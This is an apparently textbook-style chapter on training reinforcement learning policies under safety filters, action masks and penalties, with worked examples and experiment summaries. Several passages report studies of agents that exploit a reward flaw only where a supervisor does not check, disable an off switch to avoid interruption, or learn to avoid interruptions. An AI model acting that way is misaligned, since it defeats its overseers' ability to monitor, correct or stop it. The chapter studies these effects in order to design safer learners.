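Suppose the cart first comes to a fork, where it can take a side road for 1 point or continue to the crossing. At the crossing, stopping earns 0 points, going slowly earns 3 and going fast earns 5. The reward does not reflect the danger to pedestrians, so engineers add a rule that turns "fast" into "stop". They train in a simulator and switch the rule on at random in 90% of visits, so that the training data also includes some fast crossings. Later rewards are not discounted (γ = 1).

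The most direct objective is to maximize the average return in actual runs:

π = arg max E[Σ γᵗ rₜ].

Evolution strategies work this way. They try many variants of a policy and move toward the ones that earn the most. Proposing "fast" earns 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points on average and proposing "slow" earns 3, so the cart learns to continue to the crossing and go slowly. Langlois and Everitt's first proposition is that a policy meets this objective exactly when it is optimal with the rules in place. This follows from the definition, because the returns already include the rules' effects.

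Q-learning instead estimates Q(s, a), the return from executing action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Its estimates should satisfy the Bellman optimality equation,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state. The policy then picks the action with the highest Q. The function P_A doesn't appear in this equation, so the solution is the same with and without the rule. The second proposition follows directly: Q-learning's solution is the best policy for a world without rules. In the example, the cart earned 5 points whenever it really went fast, so Q(fast) is 5. The cart continues to the crossing, proposes "fast" and earns 0.5 on average. More training doesn't correct this, because the program counts each forced stop as a result of "stop", not of "fast".

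Policy-value methods such as Sarsa replace the maximum with an action a′ that comes from the current policy:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)].

With a rule layer, the programmer has to decide whether a′ in the Sarsa update is the proposed or the executed action. Langlois and Everitt call the first version Virtual Sarsa and the second Empirical Sarsa.

Virtual Sarsa uses the proposed action, drawn from π. P_A drops out again, and the equation gives the value that π would have without rules. A policy that always picks the action with the highest of these values is optimal without rules, by a standard theorem. The third proposition is therefore that Virtual Sarsa has the same solution as Q-learning.

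Empirical Sarsa uses the executed action, drawn from P_A, so by the fourth proposition Q(s, a) is the true return from executing a now and continuing under the rules. But the policy still picks its current action as if the system were certain to execute it. At the crossing, the cart would propose "fast". It correctly expects only 0.5 points there on average, so it takes the side road instead.

| Learner | At the fork | Proposal at the crossing | Average reward |
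|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximization | crossing | slow | 3 |
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | crossing | fast | 0.5 |
| Empirical Sarsa | side road | fast | 1 |

Empirical Sarsa's equations may also have no solution. In Langlois and Everitt's example, the first of three actions ends the episode with 2 points, the second ends it with −2, and the third earns 1 point and leads back to the same state. A rule replaces the third action with the second only if the policy always chooses the third. With γ = 0.9, the third action has the highest value as long as the policy sometimes chooses another action. Once the policy always chooses the third, the rule applies, the third action's value drops to 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, and the first action is better. No policy is therefore optimal under the action values it produces.

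### Experiments with supervised agents

Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions in a small environment called Simulation-Oversight. An agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. It can then complete the task or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before a real task, a supervisor simulates the agent's policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points.

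All 100 training runs of each algorithm ended with the same policy. The last column gives the average reward that follows from the rules of the environment.

| Algorithm | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploit | exploit (aborted) | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploit | exploit (aborted) | 0.6 |
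| Evolution strategy | reality | complete | exploit | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and always completed the task would earn 1.8. The evolution strategy earned more because its policy behaved well only in the simulation that the supervisor checked, but it needed far more training data than the other algorithms. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable even though they earn the least, because their repeated attempts to exploit the flaw show the supervisor that the reward is wrong.

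In two further tests, the agents crossed small grids to reach a goal. In one, a supervisor might stop the agent for good unless it first disabled its off switch. In the other, the agent could get a small reward by drinking whisky on the way, but random actions then replaced 90% of its choices. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone and drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy did the opposite. Each algorithm either ignored changes to its actions in both tasks or took them into account in both, so it behaved as its designers would want in only one.

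The propositions don't cover policy gradient methods, which train many of today's networks. Langlois and Everitt tested a simple policy gradient method, REINFORCE, in a setting where the system mostly executed whichever actions the policy gave low probability. REINFORCE earned −0.54 on average, compared with −0.46 for Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa, and 0.55 for the evolution strategy. Its final policy differed from all the others, and they leave an explanation to future work.

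### Interruptions and the limits of the theory

Langlois and Everitt build on *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016), which studies human interruptions. Its example is a warehouse robot that gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. If the robot learns these interruptions as part of its task, it has a reason to stay indoors even on dry days.

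Orseau and Armstrong give a numerical example with two states and a discount factor of γ = 0.5. An agent can stay in the first state and earn 0.9 per step, or move between the two states and earn 1 per step. With discounting, staying is worth 1.8 in total and moving is worth 2. An interruption in the second state forces an action that earns nothing. If this happens at least half the time, moving is worth less than 1.75, so an agent that accounts for interruptions stays in the first state.

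They prove that Q-learning still learns to move, while ordinary Sarsa, which uses executed actions, may learn to stay. They also propose Safe Sarsa, which, like Virtual Sarsa, draws the next action from the uninterrupted policy.

These proofs require the system to execute every action in every state infinitely often. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the probability of an interruption rise toward 1 slowly enough to meet this condition. A rule that always blocks an action breaks the condition, so Q-learning can no longer be relied on to learn as if the rule were absent. If the rule at the crossing is always on, the cart never goes fast, and Q(fast) keeps its starting value. If that value is 0, the cart learns to go slowly, but if it is 10, the cart keeps proposing "fast" forever. If a neural network computes the Q-values, training on other actions can also change Q(fast).

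An engineer can also make Q-learning adapt. Krasowski and colleagues describe a version for masked actions in which the maximum covers only the actions allowed in the next state:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[max over allowed a′ of Q(s′, a′)].

This would help the robot that waited forever at a blocked doorway because its scores were calculated as if it could go through one step later. With the new equation, the detour scores 8.2 and waiting one step before taking it scores 8.1, so the robot takes the detour immediately. The program needs a list of allowed actions for each next state, which a shield or mask can supply.

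Whether a learner should adapt to the rules depends partly on how long they will stay in place. A learner that ignores them keeps proposing blocked actions, so its performance depends on the actions the rules substitute. This can be acceptable if the rules apply only during training, for example when a person rescues a robot from the rain. If the rules are permanent, a policy that adapts usually gets more reward, but it may come to depend on them and fail if somebody removes them. Any learner that takes the rules into account may also come to prefer states where they restrict it less.

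### Which action to record

After each step, the program stores the state, either the proposed or the executed action, the reward and the next state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends using the executed action to train the critic, the part of the program that estimates returns. Otherwise, the critic would attribute outcomes to actions that never took place.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) instead treats the safety filter as part of the environment. If φ(s, a) is the action the filter executes when the policy proposes a, the new environment has

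T_φ(s′ | s, a) = T(s′ | s, φ(s, a)) and r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a)).

In this environment, the outcome does belong to the proposed action, because it is what happens when the policy proposes a.

A critic can consistently be trained on either executed or proposed actions. It estimates the return from carrying out a in the first case and from proposing a in the second. Langlois and Everitt note that Q-learning would learn to avoid the bottle in the whisky test if the program recorded each action before the random replacement. Recording proposals works only if the change depends solely on the state and the proposed action, so it wouldn't work for the supervisor in Simulation-Oversight, who also checks what the policy would do elsewhere.

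If the rule at the crossing is always on and replaces "fast" with "slow" instead of "stop", a learner would arrive at the values in the last three columns.

| Proposed | Executed | Reward | Proposed action recorded | Proposed action recorded, with a penalty of 1 | Executed action recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop | stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| slow | slow | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| fast | slow | 3 | 3 | 2 | no data |

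If the program records executed actions, the learner has to extrapolate the value of "fast". A model that fits a straight line through 0 for stopping and 3 for going slowly would predict 6, and the cart would keep proposing "fast". *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a similar gap in critics that estimate safety. A critic trained only on a safe policy's actions rarely evaluates other actions during training, but a filter relies on its estimates for those actions.

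A program that penalizes each intervention has to assign the penalty to the proposed action. If it recorded the executed action instead, the penalty for proposing "fast" would lower the value of "slow". Suppose half the records of "slow" came from proposals to go fast. A penalty of 1 would lower the value of "slow" from 3 to 2.5. A penalty of 7 would lower it to −0.5, so the cart would learn to stop.

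*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) keeps two sets of records. The policy and its critic learn from the proposed action and the penalized reward. A separate model, which predicts how the environment will change, learns from the executed action because that action caused the change.

The learning algorithm matters too. On-policy methods learn only from the current policy's own choices, so Krasowski and colleagues expect them to do better with proposed actions. Off-policy methods can learn from actions that another policy chose, so executed actions may suit them better. Krasowski and colleagues compared four kinds of record on a simulated drone that had to hold its position, averaging over five algorithm versions with ten training runs each:

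- Recording the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, whether the rule layer used random replacement or projection.
- Recording the proposed action without a penalty did much worse with projection than with replacement.
- Recording the executed action helped with projection but lowered performance with replacement.
- Storing two records for each unsafe proposal, one with the executed action and one with the proposed action and a penalty, gave the same pattern.

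This supports a penalty as the first thing to try, but an average over five algorithm versions can't show which record suits each one.

### When different proposals have the same effect

In the cart example, recording proposals without a penalty gives "fast" and "slow" the same value, because the rule makes both lead to the same action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. The tie does no harm while the rule is on, but the policy has no reason to stop proposing "fast". *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) reports that one such policy collided in 98% of episodes when run without its rule.

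With continuous actions, aliasing can also stop the policy from improving while the rule is on. In the earlier thrust example, projection turns every proposal above 0.8 into 0.8. Suppose the reward for executing thrust u is −(u − 0.5)², which is highest at 0.5. Every proposal from 0.8 to 1.0 then gets a reward of −0.09, so a critic trained on proposals has zero slope there. A policy that proposes 1.0 and learns by following the critic's slope therefore stays at 1.0.

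Another design, which Cinun and Hu use for their walking robot, makes the filter part of the policy. The critic learns from executed actions, and the program calculates how a change in the proposal would change the executed action. By the chain rule, the slope for the proposal is

(slope of the critic at the executed action) × (slope of the filter at the proposal).

At a proposal of 1.0, this is −0.6 × 0 = 0. The critic's slope of −0.6 correctly shows that less thrust would be better, but multiplying it by the filter's slope of 0 removes that information.

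Markgraf and colleagues prove that both designs have the same best achievable return. The updates are also identical for algorithms that sample their actions and use critics that estimate the value of states instead of actions. The updates differ for TD3, whose policy outputs a single action and follows the critic's slope. In simulation, TD3 did about equally well with either design on a pendulum, but clearly better with the filter in the environment on a drone, a building's energy system and a navigation task. One likely reason is that a learned critic is never perfectly flat, so its errors can still move the policy, while the filter's slope is exactly zero.

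A penalty restores the missing slope. If the program subtracts w · (u − 0.8)² for proposals above 0.8, the slope at 1.0 becomes −0.4w, which pushes the proposal down toward the safe range. In the tests, penalties of this kind or similar terms in the policy's training objective removed the convergence problems that TD3 had with the filter in the policy. The best version with the filter in the policy then matched or beat the penalized version with the filter in the environment, but took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. Large values of w, however, made results on the pendulum much worse when the filter was in the environment.

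Gadipudi and colleagues avoid the tie by learning only from executed actions. They use implicit Q-learning, in which the critic never scores an action that is missing from the data, so the method needs no estimate of the value of "fast". The policy learns to imitate executed actions, giving more weight to those that turned out better than expected. All of these actions have passed through the filter, but the filter also keeps robots from getting close to a collision, so the data contains few near-collision states. The researchers therefore generate artificial ones, compute what the filter would do in each, and train the policy to imitate that as well.

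## Training with the rules switched on

An engineer who knows which rules a system will run under can train the policy under the same rules. The policy then trains in the states that the rules' corrections lead to and can learn to plan around actions the rules don't allow.

### A drone that trains under its filter

In 2024, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested three changes to ordinary training on a simulated Crazyflie, a small drone:

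- The safety filter corrects the policy's actions during training as well as in use.
- The program subtracts α times the squared size of each correction from the reward.
- Every episode starts in a state from which the filter can find a safe plan. The program draws starting states at random and discards the others.

The drone had to fly a figure eight in five seconds, inside limits that were 5% smaller than the figure itself. The highest possible return was 250. For comparison, the researchers trained other policies without a filter and subtracted a fixed penalty β for every step that broke a limit. They then tested all the policies with the filter on and off.

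| Training | Return, filter on | Return, filter off | Jerkiness, filter on | Training steps that broke a limit | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% | 2.3 ms |
| No filter, β = 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% | 2.8 ms |
| All three changes, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% | 11.6 ms |
| All three changes, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% | 13.5 ms |

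With the filter on, the best policy trained under it scored 7% higher than the policy that had trained with neither filter nor penalty. Its lead over the best penalized policy was only 2%, which is small next to the spread of about 14 points within each group. The large difference is in how often the drone broke its limits during training. (The rate isn't zero because the researchers softened the limits so that the filter could always find a solution.)

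Policies trained with the filter also learned in fewer steps. The fastest policy without a filter took 1.8 times as many steps to pass a return of 200 as the fastest policy with one. But each step with the filter took five times as long to compute, so in this simulator the filtered policy needed almost three times as much computing time.

The researchers also trained policies in a more detailed simulator and flew them on a real Crazyflie. The maximum return was 375, and the policy trained with all three changes and α = 1 averaged 316, compared with 264 for the one trained with neither filter nor penalty and 312 for one trained with a penalty of β = 1. In this simulator, the filter made each training step only 14% slower, because the simulation took most of the time.

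### Conditions under which a filter costs nothing

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that, under certain conditions, a policy trained with a filter can eventually reach as high a return as the best policy that never fails, even though the filter takes some options away.

Let Ω\* be the largest set of states from which the system can avoid failure forever, which is the winning region of a shield. An action is safe in state s if every state it can lead to lies in Ω\*. A perfect filter φ has two properties for every s in Ω\*:

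1. φ(s, a) is safe, whatever the proposed action a.
2. φ(s, a) = a if a is already safe.

The theorem assumes that every episode starts in Ω\*, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time. Three results follow. First, the system never leaves Ω\* during training, whatever the learning algorithm. Second, an algorithm that converges without a filter also converges with one, provided its usual conditions, such as enough exploration, still hold. Third, if a policy's return is within ε of the best possible in the filtered environment, then the policy and filter together achieve a return within ε of that of the best policy that never fails.

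The last part follows from the equation for the best achievable value under the filter,

V(s) = max over all proposals a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] },

where s′ is the state that follows φ(s, a). By property 1, φ(s, a) is always a safe action. By property 2, every safe action is the result of at least one proposal, namely itself. The maximum over all proposals is therefore the same as the maximum over all safe actions, and this is the equation for the best policy that never fails.

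The proof holds whichever action replaces an unsafe one. The replacement can matter a lot for a policy trained without the filter, but a policy that has learned perfectly can get the best return without needing any replacements.

The paper's summary of the result refers to a "sufficiently permissive" filter, but the theorem requires that the filter never change a safe action (property 2). The theorem includes no formula for how much a slightly stricter filter would reduce return.

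The conclusion fails if the rule is too strict, because the policy then cannot reach some safe actions, whatever it proposes. Suppose the delivery cart's crossing is empty half the time, and going fast is safe whenever it is empty. A perfect filter lets the cart earn 5 points at an empty crossing and 3 at a busy one, or 4 on average. A rule that always blocks "fast" limits it to 3, and training cannot recover the missing point. A little excess caution can also cause a large loss. For example, an extra 10 centimeters of clearance around obstacles might close the only doorway to the goal.

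The same argument still applies if "safe" is replaced with "allowed by the rules", as long as the rules always leave an allowed action. The policy can learn the best behavior the rules permit, so any remaining loss comes from the rules, and only an engineer can remove it.

The theorem covers filters that depend only on the current state, so it doesn't directly cover rules with memory. For example, Katz's rule for Custard blocks an output after ten identical rounds, so it may treat the same proposal differently in two situations that look alike to the network. To apply the theorem here, an engineer would have to include the number of identical rounds in the state and give it to the policy as an input.

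In the paper's experiments, a simulated car either drove to a goal among pillars or circled at speed inside a square wall. Before the car took a proposed action, one of the filters simulated that action and then up to 100 steps of a learned backup policy. It accepted the action only if the car could come to a stop. With this filter on, the car broke no safety rule in any of the five training runs on each task. Its final return matched that of standard learners on the first task and exceeded it on the second.

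However, the backup policy took 2 million training steps, compared with 100,000 to 150,000 for each task policy, and the violation counts cover only the task policies' training. Engineers can reuse the filter, without retraining the backup policy, for every task with the same environment and definition of failure.

### Robots that keep their filter

A theorem about perfect filters and unlimited training doesn't show how much a real policy gains. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Turning Safety into Competence*, using two games between simulated four-legged robots. In the first, the robots race to each other's end of a small field, and a robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. In the second, one robot attacks a line and the other defends it.

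One group of policies trained with a learned safety filter and kept using it afterwards. Other groups trained without a filter, using standard methods to discourage violations. The researchers tested these groups with and without the same filter added after training. The table shows three of the four standard methods.

| Training | Filter in use | Games won, race | Games without a violation, race | Games won, attack and defense | Games without a violation, attack and defense |
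|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the filter | yes | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Episode ends at a violation | no | 56.0% | 84.2% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| Episode ends at a violation | added | 51.3% | 87.6% | 46.0% | 69.1% |
| Fixed penalty | no | 52.8% | 75.9% | 51.4% | 68.9% |
| Fixed penalty | added | 53.5% | 89.2% | 41.6% | 76.6% |
| Adjustable penalty | no | 37.2% | 69.1% | 63.0% | 67.6% |
| Adjustable penalty | added | 44.6% | 91.5% | 49.5% | 75.7% |

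In the race, adding the filter after training made the robots about as safe as those that had trained with it, but they still won far fewer games. In the attacking game, adding the filter lowered the win rate for all three methods in the table, by as much as 22 percentage points.

Wu and colleagues explain that policies trained without the filter keep proposing unsafe actions, while policies trained with it learn tactics that avoid needless corrections. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't report how often the filter corrected an action. Cinun and Hu tested their walking robot with its filter switched off, which gives better evidence that policies learn to avoid corrections.

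*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison by changing only whether the policy trained through the filter. With this training, a simulated car that drives in circles had an average return of 19.2, and 100% of its runs were safe. Without it, the average return was 9.0, and 98.4% of runs were safe. These figures come from only three training runs per version, but the gap in return is much larger than the variation between training runs.

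In that method, the filter and the policy learn at the same time. A new policy trained through a finished, frozen filter reached a return of 18.5, and every run was safe, so a new policy can learn to work with an existing filter.

The advantage was smaller on a simulated humanoid robot that walked near an area reserved for people. FAITH kept 99.95% of 4,096 runs safe (all but about 2) and retained 97% of an unfiltered policy's return. But adding a simpler filter to that same policy after training kept 99.71% of runs safe (all but about 12) with practically the same return. The difference in safety may be due to the filter itself rather than the training.

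In a harder test, the researchers pushed the humanoid at the start of each run. FAITH kept it out of the reserved area in 85.5% of runs, compared with 84.5% for the best setting of the simpler filter. FAITH's return was 31% lower because, when pushed hard, the humanoid fell away from the area instead of keeping its balance.

### Policies that can't do without the filter

The drone policy trained with α = 1 scored 214 with its filter and 31 without it. It had learned to control the drone while the filter corrected its actions, so the same actions had different effects once the filter was removed. With a stronger penalty for corrections (α = 10), the policy still had an average return of 211 without the filter, but the drone sometimes broke its limits.

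Gadipudi and colleagues tested a more dangerous case, in which three simulated robots started on a circle and had to cross to the opposite side past four obstacles. When the researchers trained a standard learning algorithm with the filter on and then removed the filter, at least one robot collided in 98.3% of episodes. The causes were action aliasing and the lack of near-collisions in the training data.

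The researchers wanted to remove the filter because it has to know every robot's position and proposed action, and because its computing time grew from 0.3 milliseconds for three robots to 16.9 for twenty. A separate policy on each robot takes 0.6 milliseconds however many robots there are. They therefore trained the policy to imitate the filter, a process called distillation. Each training update includes these steps:

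1. The program generates 256 artificial situations. In 40% of them, it places robots within 0.6 meters of an obstacle, a wall or each other and heads them toward it. The rest come from the training runs, half of them with random changes.
2. A simple controller proposes an action toward each robot's goal, and the filter corrects it. Call the corrected action y.
3. The program adjusts the network to reduce the average of ‖π(o) − y‖², where o is what the robot's own sensors report and π(o) is the policy's action.

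No robot carries out any of these actions, so this training causes no collisions.

Gadipudi and colleagues also prove how accurate the imitation has to be. Let h be the gap between a robot and an obstacle minus a safety margin ρ. The filter lets h shrink at a speed of at most αh, where α is now a setting of the filter. Let ν be the amount by which the policy exceeds that speed. For robots that can change velocity instantly, with time steps of length Δt,

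h_{t+1} ≥ (1 − αΔt) · h_t − Δt · ν_t.

If ν never exceeds some value N and h starts at zero or more, then h never falls below −N/α. The robot hits the obstacle only if h falls below −ρ. With the researchers' values, α = 3 per second and ρ = 7.5 centimeters, the robot can't hit the obstacle as long as it never exceeds the filter's speed limit by 0.225 meters per second or more. Small mistakes don't add up over time, because the speed limit gets stricter as the robot gets closer to the obstacle.

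They also bound the probability of a collision with a given obstacle at each step by

C · (average of ν² over the distillation situations) / (αρ)²,

where C measures how much more often the robots meet any kind of situation in use than in distillation. This bound is very loose. With C = 1 and a typical ν of 0.05 meters per second, it allows a 4.9% chance of collision per step, which is no guarantee at all over an episode of 1,000 steps. A policy with roughly that error collided in only 0.7% of test episodes. For robots with inertia, an extra term can use up most of the safety margin, so the researchers rely on tests.

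The table shows results without the filter for robots with inertia that sense only their surroundings. All the policies had trained with three robots.

| Training method | Episodes with a collision, 3 robots | Robots that reached their goal, 3 robots | Episodes with a collision, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard learner | 98.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Standard learner with distillation | 0% | 95.4% | 13.0% |
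| Implicit Q-learning | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Implicit Q-learning with distillation | 0% | 93.4% | 7.0% |
| Distillation only | 0% | 93.2% | 2.0% |

Distillation accounts for most of the improvement, since it also brought the standard learner's collisions to zero. It made the robots more cautious, and some never reached their goals. In these scenes, though, even the filter got only 95% of robots to their goals. Doubling distillation's weight in training cut collisions among 16 robots from 7.0% to 1.3%.

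Across six settings with one or three robots, policies with local sensing had no collisions in 1,800 episodes. Each setting had 300 episodes, so the true collision rate in any one of them could still be as high as about 1%. Policies that received the positions of everything in the arena collided in 7% to 8% of episodes in the most crowded setting, because they cut through narrow gaps.

A penalty worked poorly compared with distillation in this task. CBF-RL trains with the filter and penalizes both unsafe proposals and corrections. When three robots with inertia then ran without the filter, collisions still occurred in 23% to 67% of episodes.

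The researchers also flew the distilled policies on real drones. In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without touching anything. In the other flight, two drones met in a narrow opening and the policy steered them into each other. A working filter would probably have prevented this, so distillation makes most sense when the filter is too slow or needs information the robots won't have once deployed.

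### Rules that prevent their own refutation

Training with a rule on also determines which data the engineers collect. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, studied an extreme case, in which software derived the rules from the behavior of the policy they applied to. The policy learned to balance a pole on a cart for up to 500 steps. The software divided the possible inputs into 256 cells. If the policy had chosen the same action in a cell at least eight times and on at least 70% of its visits, the software made that action mandatory there by masking all others. It updated the rules every 50 episodes, using all the data collected so far.

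Suppose the policy goes left on 8 of its first 10 visits to a cell. The software then makes "go left" a rule and blocks going right. After 90 more visits, the policy has gone left 98 times out of 100. Support for the rule has risen from 80% to 98%, even though the policy could not go right on any of those 90 visits.

Across eight training runs, the mask forced the action on 36.7% to 74.4% of steps. On average, 68% of the observations behind the final rules came from steps where the mask had forced the action. The software never withdrew a rule or changed the action a rule forced, because the runs never produced the data that could have refuted one.

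The policy also learned nothing directly from the forced steps, because the derivative with respect to every score is zero when a mask leaves only one action.

The policies trained with rules balanced the pole for 272 steps on average with the rules on and 225 with them off, compared with 327 for policies trained without rules. With the rules on, three of the eight runs did better than their counterparts and five did worse. The standard error of the average difference is about 100 steps, so these runs don't establish that such rules usually hurt performance. In one run, the network lasted 486 steps with its rules off but only 96 with them on, so at least some of the rules were clearly bad.

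When a human-written rule leaves only one action, a policy that trains through a mask gets no direct learning signal on that step. A rule that leaves several actions does less harm, because the policy can still learn to choose among them. A rule that always blocks an action also prevents the system from collecting data on what that action would do.

The feedback loop doesn't carry over automatically, because people normally write rules for reasons that come from outside the training run. It can return if people later use the logs to judge a rule. If a robot was forced to obey a rule 10,000 times and had no accidents, an engineer might conclude that the rule is necessary, even though the blocked action might have been harmless too. Recording the actions the policy proposes helps only a little, because it shows how often the policy would have broken the rule but not what would have happened.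 To find that out, the engineer has to lift the rule in some simulated episodes, or in the real system if mistakes there are harmless.

### When it is worth the cost

Training with the rules makes the most sense when they will stay in place and often change what the policy does. It doubled the return in the car-circling task and cut costs by 39% in Brorholt and colleagues' car-following test. It is also the natural choice when a policy learns on a real machine, where each violation during training can cause damage.

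Training with the rules on helps less when corrections are rare or the policy already has another reason to respect the limits. The best penalized drone policy came within 2% of the best one trained under the filter, though another penalized policy fell 7% short. Engineers should therefore try penalties of several sizes, adding the filter after training, before running a slow filter at every training step. When a rule takes as little compute as the one against empty slots in DeepRM, training with it on is an easy default.

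The added training time depends on the simulator as well as the filter. The drone's filter made training steps five times slower in a fast simulator and 14% slower in a detailed one. A learned filter also has to be trained first, which can take longer than training the policy. If a network already works well and is expensive to retrain, as with Aurora, a rule added afterwards may be good enough, provided the engineers test the two together.

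### When a rule changes later

Training with the rules prepares a policy for those particular rules. The optimality theorem assumes the filter never changes, so after a change its conclusion no longer holds for the old policy. When a rule is added or made stricter, the policy is in much the same position as one that never trained with it, and may perform worse. In the attacking game, most robots won fewer games once the filter was added. This evidence is indirect, because their policies had trained with no filter rather than with an older version.

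Small changes to the filter between training and testing may do little harm. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained their policies with a filter that minimized only the current correction, then tested them with one that also took the next step into account. For the real drone, they also replaced the filter's model of the drone with one based on flight data. The policies still flew well, but neither change altered the limits the filter enforced.

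Relaxing a rule can change behavior immediately. In the earlier thrust example, a policy kept proposing 1.0 under a cap of 0.8. If an engineer raises the cap to 0.9, the motor starts running at 0.9, although the policy was never trained on the results of that thrust. Removing a mask also allows actions whose scores training never corrected, such as "descend" in Craftax.

It therefore makes sense to test a policy again in simulation after making the rules stricter or looser, and to compare its task performance and intervention rate with the earlier values. If they get worse, the engineer can train the policy further with the new rules on. The experiments described here don't measure how much extra training that takes.

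A distilled policy is harder to update, because distillation copies the rule into the network's weights. If the required clearance later increases from 10 centimeters to 20, engineers have to change the filter, repeat the distillation and test the new policy from the beginning.

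## Using the same rules as a training cost instead of a veto

Distillation trains a network to imitate a filter's corrections. In an older approach, the system executes whatever the policy chooses and records each choice that a rule would have blocked. Training counts each recorded choice as a cost, so the policy learns to avoid such choices. If it learns this well enough, engineers can run the finished policy without a rule layer. The penalties for invalid actions in µRTS were a simple form of this approach.

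### A fixed penalty

Yerushalmi, Amir and colleagues (2022), in *Scenario-Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used scenarios to make Aurora share a connection more fairly. They wrote one scenario, meant to block a third increase of the sending rate in a row, and ran it alongside the training. Whenever Aurora chose an action that the scenario blocked, the program replaced the usual reward R with

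α · R − Δ.

They set α to 0 and Δ to 4.5, so a violation always earned −4.5, however much it helped the traffic.

An agent trained the usual way broke the rule in 9% to 11% of its steps, compared with 0.34% for the penalized agent. Both reached a similar reward, but the penalized agent needed about 40,000 rounds of training instead of 3,000. With a penalty below 2 points, the agent didn't learn the rule, and with a penalty of 10 points or more, it had trouble learning its main task.

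The researchers counted violations but didn't measure how much bandwidth other senders got. An agent can repeatedly raise its rate twice and then hold it once without ever breaking the rule, while taking more and more of the connection.

### A budget for violations

Instead of choosing a penalty, engineers can choose how many violations they will accept. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost and a limit dₖ for each rule k. Training then looks for the policy π with the highest expected return J_R(π) among those whose expected cost Jₖ(π) is at most dₖ. A common method turns this into

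max over π, min over λ ≥ 0 of J_R(π) − Σ λₖ (Jₖ(π) − dₖ).

The multiplier λₖ is the price of breaking rule k. After each round of training, the program changes it to

max(0, λₖ + η (Jₖ(π) − dₖ)),

where η is a step size. The price rises while the policy is over its limit and falls while it is under.

Suppose the delivery cart earns 5 points for crossing fast and 3 for crossing slowly, each fast crossing has a cost of 1, and the limit is 0.1 per crossing. The best policy within the limit goes fast a tenth of the time and earns 3.2 points on average. But the cart does best by always going fast when the penalty weight on the cost is below 2, and by always going slowly when it is above 2. With η = 0.5, the weight rises from 0 to 2.25 in five rounds, and the cart slows down. The weight then falls by 0.05 per round until it drops below 2, and the cart speeds up again. About one round in ten produces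 a fast cart, so training meets the limit on average, but no single policy goes fast a tenth of the time, as the engineers wanted.

Real policies change more gradually, but the multiplier is still hard to set. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that a multiplier that is too small allows violations during training, while one that starts too large slows learning. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the best multiplier for a fixed policy jumps from zero to its maximum as the policy's cost crosses the limit. Its method adds terms that make this change continuous.

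### Three rules for the Turtlebot

Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming*, combined such a budget with scenarios. Their Turtlebot had to reach a target without a map. Its network received seven distance readings and the target's distance and direction, and it could move forward or turn 30 degrees left or right. Even successful policies wasted time, so the researchers wrote three rules:

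- After turning one way, the robot shouldn't turn back the other way before it has moved forward.
- It shouldn't turn more than 180 degrees in one direction.
- It shouldn't turn at all when the target is straight ahead and the path is clear.

Each choice that violated a rule had a cost of 1. The standard multiplier method reduced violations but left the robot with a low success rate, so Corsi and colleagues changed it. The multipliers stay at zero until the robot has succeeded in more than 60% of its last 100 episodes. Together they can account for at most half the total weight, and the reward accounts for the rest. A violation therefore never counts for more than one point of reward, the amount the robot loses in a collision.

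With all three rules, the average success rate rose from about 87% to 95% across more than 100 training runs per method. The researchers also used the verification tool Marabou to search 60 networks from each method, all with success rates of at least 85%, for inputs that would make them break a rule. The last three columns cover the networks trained with the rules.

| Rule | Violations per episode, ordinary training | Violations per episode, trained with the rules | Proved to follow the rule | Found to break it | Undecided |
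|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No turning back and forth | 13 | almost none | 38 | 22 | 0 |
| No turns beyond 180° | 3 | almost none | 41 | 0 | 19 |
| No turning when the path is clear | 17 | almost none | 34 | 9 | 17 |

Marabou couldn't prove that any of the 60 ordinary networks followed any of the rules. The improvement is large, but all three rules discourage wasted movement, so following them probably helps the robot reach its target. A rule that works against the task would be a harder test.

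The first rule also depends on the robot's previous turn. A scenario used as a veto can store that turn, but the network has to follow the rule without receiving it as an input.

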